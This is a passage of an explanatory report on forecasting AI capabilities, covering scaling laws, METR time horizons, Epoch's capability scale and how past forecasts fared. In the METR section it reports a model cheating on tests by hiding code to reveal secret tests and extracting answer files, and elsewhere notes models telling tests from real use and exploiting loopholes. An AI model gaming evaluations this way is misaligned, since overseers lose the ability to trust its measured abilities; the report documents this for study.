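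*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have observed sharp changes in smooth measures, in the loss on individual examples, and in models' internal activity. They still can't generally tell which jumps in behaviour come from a real change inside the model.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

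A smooth measure can still be hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured how closely the results on each question followed training compute, and how this changed as they turned a model's raw probabilities into a score.

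A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, including many that aren't among the options in a multiple-choice question. To score the question, the tester takes the probabilities of the listed options, rescales them to add up to 100%, and counts the answer as right if the correct option has the largest share.

On ARC Challenge, a science exam, the logarithm of the correct option's raw probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. Rescaling the probabilities into shares reduced that figure to about 40%. Converting the shares into right or wrong answers weakened the relationship further.

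A larger model can give the correct option a higher probability than a smaller model does and still get the question wrong, because the probability of a wrong option can rise even more. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and each of three wrong options 1%, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the correct option 10% but one of the wrong options 12%, so it answers incorrectly.

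Such errors don't cancel out over a large test, because moving probability from one wrong option to another can change an answer or leave it the same. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows, which gives a forecaster some help. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

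The Brier score, which had removed LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 paper, didn't make results much easier to predict here. It changes more gradually than accuracy, but it also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options. A metric that removes a jump from a graph may therefore still not make the next result predictable.

### When the trend reverses

OpenAI's example of GPT-4 reversing a downward trend was Hindsight Neglect, a task in which the model judges whether a bet was worth taking given its odds. In the difficult cases, a good bet loses or a bad one wins. The task comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition that collected tasks on which larger models did worse.

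Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models' results would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse than those models, but it did better.

One plausible explanation is that small models guess, somewhat larger ones learn to judge a bet by its result, and still larger ones calculate whether it was worth taking. Better learning would then lower the score before raising it. This is only a guess, but it shows how a forecast can fail even when the results from small models are clear and consistent. If scores on a dangerous task fell as models got larger, that would be weak evidence that larger models are safer.

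### Sampling until a model succeeds

One way to detect an ability early is to give small models far more attempts at each problem. A small model may succeed once in 10,000 attempts and a somewhat larger one once in 2,000, but both would probably score zero on an ordinary test, which allows one attempt per problem.

Hu, Liu and colleagues, in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), introduced PassUntil, a method that samples a massive number of answers to measure very low success rates. They found that small models improved consistently on tasks where ordinary tests showed almost no progress, and that this improvement followed a scaling law.

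They also found tasks on which improvement accelerated with scale, so a standard scaling law did not fit. A forecaster who extrapolated that law from the smallest models would predict too low a score for a large one. More sampling can reveal a curve in the results from small models, but it may not show how that curve will change at larger scales.

In practice, the number of attempts a tester can run limits how small a success rate this method can measure. At a success rate of one in 10,000, a tester needs about 10,000 attempts for each success. Estimating that rate with a typical error of about 20% takes 25 successes, or around 250,000 attempts. That is feasible for short programming exercises that a computer can check automatically, but not for a simulated cyberattack in which one attempt can use 100 million tokens, since even 10,000 attempts could use a trillion. More sampling also doesn't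 help much on a multiple-choice test, because a model with no ability still gets some answers right by guessing.

### Fine-tuning small models

A second method is to fine-tune small models, training them on the task itself, to see whether the ability then appears earlier. Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), using OpenLLaMA, a public family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They took snapshots from different points in training and measured each snapshot's progress by its pre-training loss.

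They described the jump with a simple formula:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here *L* is the model's loss, *B* is the score of a model without the ability, and *E* is the loss at which the score begins to rise. *A* sets how quickly it rises after that. Fine-tuning moved *E* to a higher loss, which means that weaker models acquired the ability, and more fine-tuning examples moved it further. The researchers fitted this shift as

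E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

where *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples. They then extended the formula down to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. The result is a prediction of when models will be able to do the task without fine-tuning.

Using only the 3-billion-parameter model, they predicted when the ability would appear in the two larger ones. On all four benchmarks they tried, the prediction was within 0.1 nats (their unit of loss) of the true point. They then withheld the later snapshots to see how early the method would have worked.

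| Benchmark | Subject | Furthest successful prediction (multiple of compute) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 3.9 |
| CoLA | grammatical judgements | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday reasoning | 1.9 |

On MMLU, for example, models trained with about 10^22 operations were enough to predict an ability that first appeared in models trained with about 4 or 5 times as many. On GSM8K, one prediction between two successful ones narrowly failed, so estimates of how far ahead an ability can be predicted are not completely dependable.

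An error of 0.1 nats can be large compared with these leads. In a separate trial, Snell and colleagues applied the method to Meta's LLaMA 2 models on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems of which even the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16%. They predicted that the ability would appear about 0.15 nats beyond that model, which they converted to a model of about 325 billion parameters, or 4.6 times the size. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats would make the predicted model size wrong by a factor of between two and three. Most of the predictions on the four benchmarks were off by less than 0.1 nats, and the smaller OpenLLaMA models need less extra compute to improve by that amount.

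Nobody could check the LLaMA 2 forecast because it concerned a model that Meta had not trained. Its margin of error was also wide, from 250 billion to 500 billion parameters.

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding ability covered a thousandfold increase in compute, but only on exercises that smaller models could already sometimes solve. Snell and colleagues started from models with almost no success and could forecast across about a two- to fourfold increase in compute. They say this falls far short of what high-stakes decisions may need. The OpenLLaMA runs used to predict MMLU performance also took less than a thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which is now an old model.

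The fine-tuned results matter for safety even without the forecast. If a small model can do a dangerous task after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, anyone who has its weights and those examples can already use it for that task. The later point, when a prompt alone is enough, matters more for people who can only use the model through a company's service.

The method needs people to supply examples of the skill. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up a change that further pre-training would have caused. They think the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills, and for models trained in a substantially different way.

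### Watching for precursors during training

Researchers can also look inside a model while it trains, as Gunner Levi Howe did in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* to predict when models would learn to copy a repeated sequence. Besides studying the public models described earlier, Howe trained 30 small networks on an artificial language, varying only the random starting point. The precursor to copying was again a mechanism that attends to the preceding token.

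Copying appeared in the 30 networks between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. The precursor crossed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, when about 15% of the training time before copying remained. The best threshold on the loss was equally accurate at predicting the order in which the networks would start copying, but it gave a median warning of only 50 steps.

Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on new networks. The rule predicted that copying would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. This was correct for all ten networks with a different width and nine of the ten trained on a different language. The rule gave no false alarms on networks that Howe had prevented from learning to copy.

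Two further experiments were designed to break the rule, and both did. In one, Howe built a language in which attending to the preceding token was useful for reasons other than copying. The precursor then appeared in all ten networks that could not learn to copy, so every alarm was false. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required a small early improvement in copying.

In the other, halving the learning rate or the batch size (the amount of text processed before each adjustment of the weights) more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability. Howe replaced the fixed gap with a ratio, in which copying appears at about 1.19 times the number of steps at which the alarm sounds (range 1.11 to 1.36). This held for all five networks in a new test.

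Suppose the same ratio applied to a large model training at a steady pace, and the alarm sounded on day 42. The ratio would put the ability's appearance at day 50, with a range from day 47 to day 57. Eight days is enough time to pause training or restrict access to the model, but probably not enough to build new security against its theft.

There is little reason yet to expect the ratio to apply to large models. The networks in the main experiments had two layers, the public models had at most about a billion parameters, and the only ability studied was copying. Howe did the work on a single graphics card and registered the predictions in his own public repository, not with an outside body. He points out that a leading developer has only one run of each large model and no matching runs in which the dangerous ability is blocked, so the developer could not measure its false-alarm rate in the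 same way.

*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) also forecasts when this copying mechanism forms. It fixed the constants in its formula before measuring the test models, which included OLMo-1B, a public model with a different design and training text. For OLMo-1B, the predicted value was 1.241 and the measured value was 1.244. This result supports the idea that copying develops on a regular schedule, but it tests a different formula and doesn't replicate Howe's ratio. The paper's advance predictions also cover only copying.

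## Extending trends across model generations

Scaling laws and alarms during training are tools for people who control the training. Outsiders who want to predict what next year's best model will be able to do usually plot past results against release dates and extend the trend.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* suggests that a model's release date works as a stand-in for everything that improves between generations, including algorithms and training compute. Release dates also have the advantage of being public.

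### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) presents the best-known trend of this kind. Most benchmarks give a percentage score, which cannot exceed 100 and means little outside the test. The paper instead measures tasks by how long they take people, because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step.

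METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR starts with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete them as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people finish in one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates.

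A model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write such a curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where *t* is the human time for the task and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

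*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *k* of about 0.86. With that value, a model with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes would succeed on 80% of attempts at 64-minute tasks, 28% at 16-hour tasks, and about 10% at 68-hour tasks.

An attacker who can retry might be satisfied with a 10% success rate, but retrying doesn't always help. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks near that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore describes average success across a set of tasks better than the chance of success on any one task.

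METR (2026) points out that a two-hour horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace at a 50% success rate, and that the model usually finishes much faster than a person would. People often misread the figure as two hours of independent work by the AI. The human in the comparison is also new to the project, so an employee who knows the code well might need far less than two hours for the same task.

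### A forecast for November 2026

In January 2026, METR (2026) released an enlarged set of 228 tasks and put Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 320 minutes. It also published three doubling times, which differ in how far back the fitted line begins. If a model's horizon is *h*₀ and the doubling time is *T*, the forecast after a time *t* is

h = h₀ × 2^(t/T).

Extending each rate for a year from Opus 4.5 gives very different forecasts:

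| Start of the fitted line | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17.4-fold | 93 hours |

A trend line fitted to many model generations uses more data, but much of that data comes from models built with methods that developers have since abandoned. Fitting the line only to recent generations makes it reflect current methods, but it then rests on so few models that one or two unusual results can change its slope.

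The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes. At the middle growth rate, those endpoints give forecasts of 20 and 84 hours, so uncertainty about one model's current ability affects the forecast almost as much as the choice of growth rate.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Extending the three rates to that date gives about 7, 8 and 10 hours, and METR's estimate was higher, at 12 hours. But as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the interval around that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, so it was compatible with all three rates. METR had also corrected a mistake in its calculations in March, so the estimate is not exactly comparable with the January figure.

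Claude Mythos Preview gives somewhat stronger evidence. The fastest rate reaches 16 hours in April 2026, the middle one in June and the slowest in October. METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart in May, at 16 hours or more. The seven-month doubling that METR first announced in 2025 was therefore too slow a forecast, at least for these tasks.

### What the slope depends on

METR changed its trend in January without testing any new models. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 existing models. The estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models made the trend steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones because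 it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

Equal steps on the chart may also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

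Leading models crossed the easy range of task lengths between GPT-4, at about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes. Some of the rapid growth in those two years may therefore come from the tasks. If so, extending that growth to longer tasks will produce forecasts that are too high. The later results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview don't show the slowdown we would then expect, but they are also the least precise.

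Developers can also raise a model's horizon by training it on the kinds of task METR uses. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so solving one or two more could raise the horizon considerably. Many of the 14 were cybersecurity challenges or machine-learning exercises, which companies have commercial reasons to train on anyway. Such training would make a model better at those tasks but might not improve its performance on others.

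### When the tasks run out

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it solves to locate a 50% point. When a model solves nearly everything, the fitted curve has no clear downward part, and the 50% point lies beyond the longest tasks in the set. A small change in the results can then move the estimate a long way.

Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Solving one more or one fewer of them changes the success rate in that range by 20 percentage points. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

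The human times are least reliable in the same range. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that should take eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. If those estimates were all twice the true times, horizons in that range would also be twice their true length, an error of one doubling.

The problem became acute in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

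METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the model's cheating. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. At a doubling time of 131 days, the choice of scoring method therefore changed the estimate by the equivalent of about 20 months of progress. METR didn't regard any of the figures as a reliable measure of the model's ability, but it judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of existing ones.

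Cybersecurity tests have run into the same limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that agents built by the security firm Armadin beat every public benchmark in the field within four weeks. The claim comes from Armadin's co-founder, who has an interest in it, but AISI's difficulty in finding a ceiling for Mythos Preview also suggests that AI capabilities are exceeding what the tests can measure.

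METR has responded by measuring other things. In July 2026 it proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors spent very roughly $2,500 of labour on each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. This kind of contest has no top score, so it should remain useful as a test for longer, although each further gain is harder to find.

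In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 on five separate tasks, including a version of the speedrun and an exercise in judging conceptual arguments. On 20 November it published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse where success required judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who extends the coding trend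 to the whole of a researcher's job has to assume that these weaker skills will improve just as quickly.

### A common scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI's answer to tests that run out is to join many of them together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α, and chooses the values that best reproduce the scores through

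score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 2. A model with a capability of 2.0 should score 27%, one at 2.5 should score 50%, and one at 3.0 should score 73%. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be placed on the same scale, as long as other models were tested on both. When an old benchmark becomes too easy, newer ones extend the scale upwards.

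On this scale, the original GPT-4 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Extending the earlier figure of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. Since few people have a feeling for what 4.4 means, Epoch also fitted a conversion to METR's measure:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

An increase of 0.55 in *C* multiplies the horizon by 7.6, which implies a doubling time of about four months. The forecast horizon for October 2028 is then 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The conversion magnifies small errors, since an error of 0.1 in *C* changes the horizon by about 45%. Epoch fitted the conversion to models with horizons no longer than a few hours, so the 17-week forecast extrapolates both the capability trend and the conversion.

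A single number also hides differences between developers. Anthropic's models tended to do better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test that uses images, while some of Google's models showed the reverse.

Most models score near zero on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so the formula has little information about how difficult those benchmarks are. Epoch thinks the formula probably overestimates their difficulty. A forecaster who used the overestimates would expect models to take longer to master the benchmarks than they will.

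Capability rises in a straight line on Epoch's scale and exponentially on METR's, though both describe much the same models. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that neither shape is a fact about capability itself. A degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has a scale for AI on which each unit is the same amount of improvement. This is a good objection to saying that AI is improving "exponentially" without naming the measure. It applies less to forecasts of when a model will pass a particular test, since anyone can check the date, but the choice of scale still determines which trend looks straight enough to extend.

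### Six routes from a date to a score

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, the paper mentioned earlier for its separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation, compared several ways of making such a forecast. Researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and the MATS training programme published it in early 2025.

Each method starts from either training compute or release date. The simplest methods fit an S-shaped curve that predicts a benchmark score directly from that input. The others use a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, then an S-shaped curve to convert that measure into a benchmark score. The general measure is either the main component of a model's scores across several benchmarks, as in Ruan and colleagues' work, or the model's Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better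 of two models' answers.

The researchers tested these routes on 38 models by fitting each route to older models and using it to predict newer ones. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for the leading models, in percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Main component of benchmark scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

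Release date gave better forecasts than compute in both two-step routes, even though compute influences ability more directly. Compute doesn't account for better algorithms, which release date captures indirectly. But the tests covered few leading models, and some forecasts reached only two months ahead, so these errors may not show how accurate a forecast of a year or more would be.

For their real forecasts, the researchers went from release date to Elo rating to score, because those ratings were available for almost every leading model. They predicted the following results for January 2026:

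| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (security exercises) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | no forecast |

A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a human expert. The forecast date for reaching that score was around December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to plan around.

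The high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. When OpenAI published its audit of the benchmark in February 2026, the best published score was 80.9%, six points below the prediction. Some of the researchers had expected the forecast to be too low, because their data contained almost no reasoning models.

Faults in the benchmark may explain part of the miss. The researchers assumed that a perfect model would score 100%, but OpenAI's audit implies that a model that can't pass the faulty problems can score at most about 84%. An S-shaped curve that levels off at 100% will overshoot near the top of such a test even if it describes the models' progress correctly. The low-elicitation forecast of 54% is harder to judge because it applies to the researchers' own simple harness, which allowed at most 50 messages per task.

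### How other forecasts turned out

AISI has repeatedly underestimated how quickly models' cybersecurity capabilities are improving. It first estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. It then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and later models exceeded that trend as well. A developer preparing for a tenfold increase in task length would expect to have about 27 months at the first rate but 16 at the second.

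Scores rose even faster in mathematics. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, its hardest problem set, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. About 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch had released a corrected, slightly smaller set in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't plausibly explain a difference of more than 90 points.

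A forecast about reasoning without written intermediate steps was also too low. Using data up to April 2026, a group of researchers predicted that the time horizon for such reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The uncertainty is wide, from 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. But even 8 minutes is above the forecast for 2028, and Astra reached it within months of the last data point.

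Expert judgement hasn't clearly done better than extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of specialists and people with a record of accurate forecasting. It asked them about METR's 80% horizon and LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. In 2026 it concluded that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

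Forecasts have also been too high, including Apollo's and one in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. That August, commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, compared the scenario with actual results. The scenario called for a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the month, and the best model had about 75%. Six months later, the best score was still below 81%.

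The scenario's forecast for the 80% time horizon was less accurate. One of its curves, on which each doubling takes less time than the last, reached four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August. Claude Opus 4.5 followed in November with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. The 50% horizon is usually about five times the 80% horizon, so its 80% horizon would be only about an hour.

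Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts of the length of tasks AI can complete with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI's performance on their own staff's work. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. METR's trend may still hold for METR's tasks, which are less messy than real ones, but the gap shows how large an error someone can make by using it to forecast performance on real work.

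These cases aren't a representative sample, because people are more likely to revisit a forecast that missed badly than one that was roughly right. The underestimates mostly came from extending a rate fitted to older models through a period when reinforcement learning was improving results in programming and mathematics. The overestimates had more varied causes: a faulty test, an assumption that growth would speed up, and a move from tidy tasks to untidy ones. Forecasters therefore can't correct for past errors by shifting every prediction a few months earlier or later.

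### A trend that changed slope

Any extrapolation fails if the rate of progress changes. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning from a small base. Once this spending made up a large part of their computing budget, it could grow no faster than the budget itself.

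The evidence so far suggests that progress has sped up, at least at one company. METR spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If that pace continued, progress expected to take 24 months at the earlier rate would take about 13 months, or between 9 and 16 given the interval.

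METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that about 80% of it came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. If better models speed up the work on their successors, the rate of progress will keep rising, and even a new straight line fitted to the past year will predict too little because it assumes a constant rate.

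Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Zvi adds that outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration because the results of publicly released models show a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise an unchanged rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A chart based on release dates shows what the public can use, and the models inside a company may already be well above the trend line.

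Outsiders can't check the finding properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic as saying the report "is missing too much", and Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but thought it was hard to tell by how much.

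The acceleration may also be narrower than it appears in a general index. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and reinforcement learning works well. It found no acceleration on a test in which models had no tools, although it had too little earlier data to rule it out.

### Skills that have not begun to improve

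Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that forecasters who rely on extending trends will miss most of what matters, because the largest changes come from tasks that current systems can't do at all.

Erdil cites a 2016 table in which the computer scientist Andrew Ng listed what AI could and couldn't do. The table doesn't mention answering questions, programming, mathematics or generating images, the abilities that seemed most important nine years later. Someone who carefully extended every trend in it would have predicted only better versions of 2016's systems. He sees the same mistake in economic forecasts that assume AI in ten years will be a cheaper and more accurate chatbot.

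His alternative is to ask how hard a task is in principle, using the human brain as proof that a solution exists. He estimates that a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 by the age of 30, which is roughly the training compute of a leading model in 2023. On this view, AI lacks an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10^45 operations, and AI developers had so far used between 10^26 and 10^30 in total.

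Erdil assumes that the amount of compute needed to find the algorithm is equally likely to fall anywhere in that gap on a logarithmic scale. If total compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the 15 or more remaining orders of magnitude, which gives up to a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the reasoning, then adds that the true figure should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

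The calculation includes abilities that no benchmark yet tests, but its result depends heavily on an upper limit that nobody can measure. If 10^36 operations were certain to be enough, the same method would give about 50% instead of 20%. The calculation also concerns human-level AI in general, so a company would learn little from it about when a model will be able to plan a particular kind of attack.

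Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do with minimal competence. This is the strongest reason to use trends as a baseline. Extrapolating a trend takes only public data, and anyone can repeat the calculation and check later whether it was right. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It has seen no sign of a slowdown that would justify a curve that levels off. But such a curve looks exponential at first, so past data can't show when a slowdown will begin.

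A baseline is also useful when its prediction is wrong. Someone who has written down a doubling time of eight months can see within a year that progress is faster and revise the estimate, as AISI did. A general belief that AI will improve quickly is too vague to check this way. But such corrections require repeated measurements that start before the skill becomes dangerous.

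## From test results to behaviour in real use

Extending a trend predicts a test score, but the people who need the forecast usually want to know things like whether a model could help an amateur make a virus, or how often it will deceive its users.

How well a test score predicts behaviour in real use depends on two properties of the test. Construct validity is the extent to which the test measures the ability it is named for. External validity is the extent to which its results hold with other people, tasks and surroundings. A multiple-choice medical exam may predict scores on other medical exams very well but fail to measure the ability to treat patients, which is a problem of construct validity. AISI's "The Last Ones" requires agents to carry out an attack, but on a network without defenders, so its external validity is in doubt.

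The "evaluation gap" that Bengio and colleagues describe can come from either problem. They report that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. They also call current capabilities "jagged", since leading models answer expert-level science questions but have trouble counting the objects in a picture. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that solves hard problems will also manage easy ones, as an employer usually can with a job candidate.

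### What a score assumes

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every test score depends on a theory of what capability is, and that AI researchers rarely state theirs. They contrast general-purpose models with a program that detects a rare disease. If one patient in 100 has the disease, a program that always answers "healthy" is right 99% of the time but detects no cases. The designers know what the program is for, so they choose a better measure than accuracy. With a general-purpose model, often nobody has said what a higher score is supposed to mean.

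Most AI benchmarks implicitly use classical test theory, which treats a score φ as a true ability θ plus random error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The tester averages over all the questions, which assumes that each is equally informative. Another theory describes ability as a list of separate skills that the test-taker either has or lacks, with each question requiring some of them. Choosing a different theory can change the forecast. Suppose a security test has 50 questions on finding flaws in software and 50 on exploiting them, and two models both score 50%. The first answers half the questions of each kind correctly, while the second answers all the questions on finding flaws correctly and none on exploiting them. If a real attack requires one success of each kind, and these are independent, the first model succeeds about 25% of the time and the second never does.

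Both theories also assume that errors are random, as a person's slips roughly are. A model's errors often aren't, because small changes in wording, settings or context can shift its results in a consistent direction. Jo and Wilson therefore add terms to the formula for each question *i*:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + εᵢ

A model's score depends partly on the question's wording, the model's settings and the context, such as the standing instructions. Suppose exam-style wording raises the score by eight points. Going from 100 questions to 10,000 cuts the typical random error from about five points to half a point, but it doesn't remove the eight-point increase. The score will therefore overstate how well the model answers users who phrase their questions differently.

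Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which researchers would record and justify their assumptions. They don't claim that one theory is correct. The card would make it easier to see which assumptions a forecast depends on, but someone would still have to check them by comparing test scores with results in the setting that matters.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Biology has one of the best checks of this kind. Language models outscore experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But a written test doesn't involve handling cells, and its questions come from experts who know what to ask.

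*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. All of them had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to one of two groups. The first group, of 77, had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 participants had the internet with AI tools blocked.

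Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on five tasks, which together model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They got goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The core steps were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a kind not known to cause disease. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

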